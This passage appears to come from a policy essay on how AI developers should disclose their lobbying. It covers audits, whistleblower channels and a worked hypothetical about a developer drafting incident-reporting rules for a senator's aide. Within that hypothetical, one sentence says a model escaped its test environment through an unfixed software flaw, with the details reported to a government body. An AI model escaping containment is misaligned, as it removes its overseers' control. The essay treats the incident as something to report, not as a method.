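Outsiders can already check some of this. POGO tracks lobbying expenditure, and the Future of Life Institute records developers' positions on individual bills. The institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) notes that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while still preferring federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations". Outsiders could compare these records with what trade associations say. But where companies disclose nothing, the institute can only report that it found no public information.

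Investors may be less help than they seem. The Good Lobby's *TGL Scorecard Responsible Lobbying Framework* (2024) ranks 27 standards and ratings by how well they cover companies' political conduct. The top one scored 139 points, while MSCI and Bloomberg, whose ratings many investors use, scored 30 and 20. A fund that relied on either would learn little about how a developer lobbies.

Someone has to look inside the company to find omitted facts. Carnstone recommends regular audits of all lobbying, with published results. An auditor could choose some of the company's past submissions at random and ask the technical staff what they knew when the company sent each one. Suppose a developer made 200 submissions in a year and left out a material fact in 20 of them. An auditor who examined 20 at random would have an 89% chance of finding at least one of these omissions. If only five submissions had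 omissions, the chance would fall to about 41%. Such audits can catch a habit of omitting facts, but they could easily miss a single omission on the year's most important bill.

Former employees and the officials who received a company's advice are more likely than others to notice that it left something out. A Senate aide who learns in June that a company's March letter omitted something should have somewhere to report it, and an engineer who knew in March should be able to disclose the omission without losing their job. A company's board could appoint someone to receive such reports, but that person should not answer to the head of policy.

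Governments would have to supply several things that companies can't:

- a secure channel for sensitive facts, with staff who can understand them and rules on who else may see them;
- engineers with enough time and computing power to check the claims that companies open to checking;
- a public record, for each bill, of the text that outsiders submitted;
- ethics officers who know the AI industry, since an interviewee told Wei and colleagues that reviews of conflicts of interest in AI are less rigorous than in older fields, partly for lack of such knowledge.

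These measures cost money, and Wei and colleagues warn that wider participation can slow policy down when AI is moving quickly. A ten-day publication rule partly addresses this by letting others comment while the office continues to work.

### A request for draft text

Incident reporting shows how the norms would work together. The usual deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. According to Stanciuc, the draft bill that Anthropic circulated would have overridden some state laws on incident reporting and given independent evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

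Suppose a senator's aide emails a developer to ask for draft text on incident reporting, and the developer wants a 15-day deadline. The developer's reply may be exempt from lobbying reports, so the public might never learn of it unless the developer discloses it.

The policy team first asks the engineers who handle incidents what happened over the past year, and learns of ten incidents that the law would probably cover. Within 72 hours, the engineers knew that eight were serious but had found the cause of only two. By the fifteenth day, they understood nine. The developer's preference is partly justified, since a full report after three days would mostly be guesswork. But it could have sent a short warning within 72 hours for eight of the ten incidents, which weakens its position.

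On Thursday the developer sends the text with a cover letter saying that this is what the company would like Congress to pass. A senior executive who has read the text signs the letter. The letter states this explicitly because Anthropic described its leaked draft as only a translation of its ideas into bill form. Mowshowitz replied that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it. 凤凰网 reports that Amodei later considered it a mistake that his staff had packaged the text to look complete.

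The letter labels its main claims:

| Claim | Label | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers recognised eight of ten serious incidents within 72 hours | Open to checking | Incident log, at CAISI |
| They knew the cause of only two by then | Open to checking | The same log |
| Early reports will often be wrong and cause needless alarm | Company's judgement | First reports under New York's law |
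| A 15-day deadline would save the company about $2 million a year | Open to checking | Staffing estimate, in confidence |

The last row describes part of the company's commercial stake. The letter adds that a longer deadline would let the company avoid reporting an incident during a product launch, and that a 72-hour rule would be harder on smaller competitors, which can't staff an incident team at weekends. The second point complicates the assumption that large developers always want the stricter rule.

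In one of the ten incidents, a model escaped its test environment through a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet. The developer gives those details to CAISI and tells the aide that it has done so. Its trade association is preparing a letter that calls any deadline under 30 days unworkable. The developer's own records show otherwise, so it tells the association that it disagrees. When the association sends the letter anyway, the developer states its disagreement publicly.

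The following week, within ten days of sending the text, the developer posts the text, the letter and the table on its website. It leaves out the senator's name because the bill is not yet public, and notes that it has withheld details of one incident for security reasons.

Other people can now respond. A safety group points to the eight incidents and proposes a short notice within 72 hours, followed by a full report within 15 days. A start-up says that its three security engineers could manage the notice but not a full report in that time. A university lawyer points out that EU data protection law already normally requires companies to report a data breach within 72 hours and lets them add details later. The aide asks CAISI to check the incident log, and CAISI finds that it matches the letter.

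The senator introduces a bill with the two-stage deadline and borrows California's 24-hour limit for imminent danger. The developer can still say it would have preferred 15 days for everything and argue for that before the committee votes. It must not fund the senator's opponent because of the bill. If the aide asks about a job that spring, the developer has to tell them to come back when they no longer work on the bill.

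The developer could instead have sent a shorter letter saying, truthfully, that "investigations of serious incidents usually take about two weeks". The aide would probably have written 15 days into the bill, and nobody outside the company would have known that it could have warned the government about eight in ten incidents within three days.
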